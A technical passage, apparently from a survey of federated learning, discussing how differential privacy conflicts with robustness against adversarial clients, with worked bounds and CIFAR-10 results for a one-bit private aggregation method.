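Methods that restrict what each client can send are easier to combine with secure aggregation. In FedMosaic, the server needs only the total score for each class, so it could work without seeing individual votes. The server would then need another way to check that no client had exceeded the permitted score.

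A client can test the finished shared model on held-out data without seeing individual updates. It can therefore decide whether to use the model even if nobody can see which clients damaged it.

### The conflict with differential privacy

In local differential privacy, each client limits the size of its update and adds random noise before sending it. The number ε measures the protection. Changing one data point can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small chance that this limit fails. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 20 for ε = 3.

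The noise makes attackers harder to distinguish from honest clients. In the example with seven clients, the honest values have an average squared distance of 0.02 from their mean. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each value raises this to 0.82 on average, so a robust rule's error bound becomes about 41 times as large. The noise also reduces the best λ. At the default settings of the simulation with 600 clients, noise with a variance of 20 would lower λ* from 0.59 to about 0.47.

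*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* tries to limit this damage by averaging over time. Each client smooths its gradients with momentum and sends clipped, noisy changes. The server then keeps a slow running average for each client, which cancels some of the noise before the robust rule combines the averages. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the average squared gradient grows with

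R = √p/(ε · √(n − f)) + √κ · √p/ε + √κ,

where p is the number of parameters. The first term is the cost of privacy, the last is the cost of attackers, and the middle term is an extra cost of dealing with both. With 20 honest clients, five adversarial ones and the lowest possible κ, the middle term is about 2.6 times the first. In a group 100 times as large with the same adversarial share, the first term falls to a tenth, but the middle term does not change. Adding clients therefore cannot remove the cost of privacy when a fixed share of them are adversarial.

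The proof assumes smooth losses and gradient noise that rarely takes extreme values. Earlier methods needed stronger assumptions, such as a fixed limit on the length of every gradient or a clean dataset at the server. The bound is still too loose to predict accuracy. With a million parameters, 20 honest clients and ε = 3, the first term alone is about 75.

In tests on MNIST with 20 honest clients, the method matched or beat two other private and robust methods. The attackers either flipped labels or sent −10 times the honest average. The values of ε ranged from 3 to 23, and at 23 the permitted factor is almost ten billion, so the formal guarantee means very little. The researchers also tried many step sizes and clipping limits. Each additional training run reveals more about the data, as would each run to test another value of λ. Five runs at ε = 3, for example, could add up to ε = 15.

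*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* uses random bits instead of added noise. For each parameter, a client whose update is x sends +1 with probability (h + x)/(2h) and −1 otherwise, where h is at least as large as any honest update. If h = 1 and ten clients all have an update of 0.2, about six will send +1 and four will send −1, so the average of the bits times h is about 0.2. An attacker can change only its own bit, which moves this average by at most 2h/10. Sending one bit per parameter also reduces the upload by a factor of 32, from 16 MB to 0.5 MB for the network above.

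The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10% of them adversarial. Each client held six of the ten classes. The geometric median used full-size updates and no privacy protection.

| Attack | One-bit, no privacy guarantee | One-bit, ε = 0.1 | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 57.7 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Sign flipping | 51.1 | 49.9 | 64.2 |
| Making all updates cancel out | 49.0 | 46.8 | 64.0 |
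| Copying one honest client | 56.7 | 58.1 | 63.9 |

The privacy guarantee itself lowered performance by about 2 points at most, and most of the gap to the geometric median existed without it. However, ε = 0.1 applies to a single round, and training lasted 300 rounds. Simple addition gives a total ε of 30, and a standard, more careful calculation gives about 11.

The paper argues that the drawback of privacy disappears as more clients join. This is true when nobody attacks, but stronger privacy requires a larger h, which also lets each attacker move the average further. If honest updates are at most 0.01, the paper's settings require an h of about 0.012 for ε = 0.1 and 0.030 for ε = 0.01. At a fixed share of attackers, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the largest shift they can cause about 2.5 times as great, however many honest clients take part.

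The researchers also designed a way to adjust h during training, in which each client reports whether its loss has risen or fallen and the server follows the majority. They turned this off in the attack tests because adversarial clients could lie about their losses.

Neither private method lets a client choose its own collaboration level. One trains a single shared model, and the other uses the same fixed penalty for every client. A client can still train a local model and compare it with the collaboratively trained one on held-out data. This comparison stays on the client, so it reveals nothing more about the client's data to the other participants.
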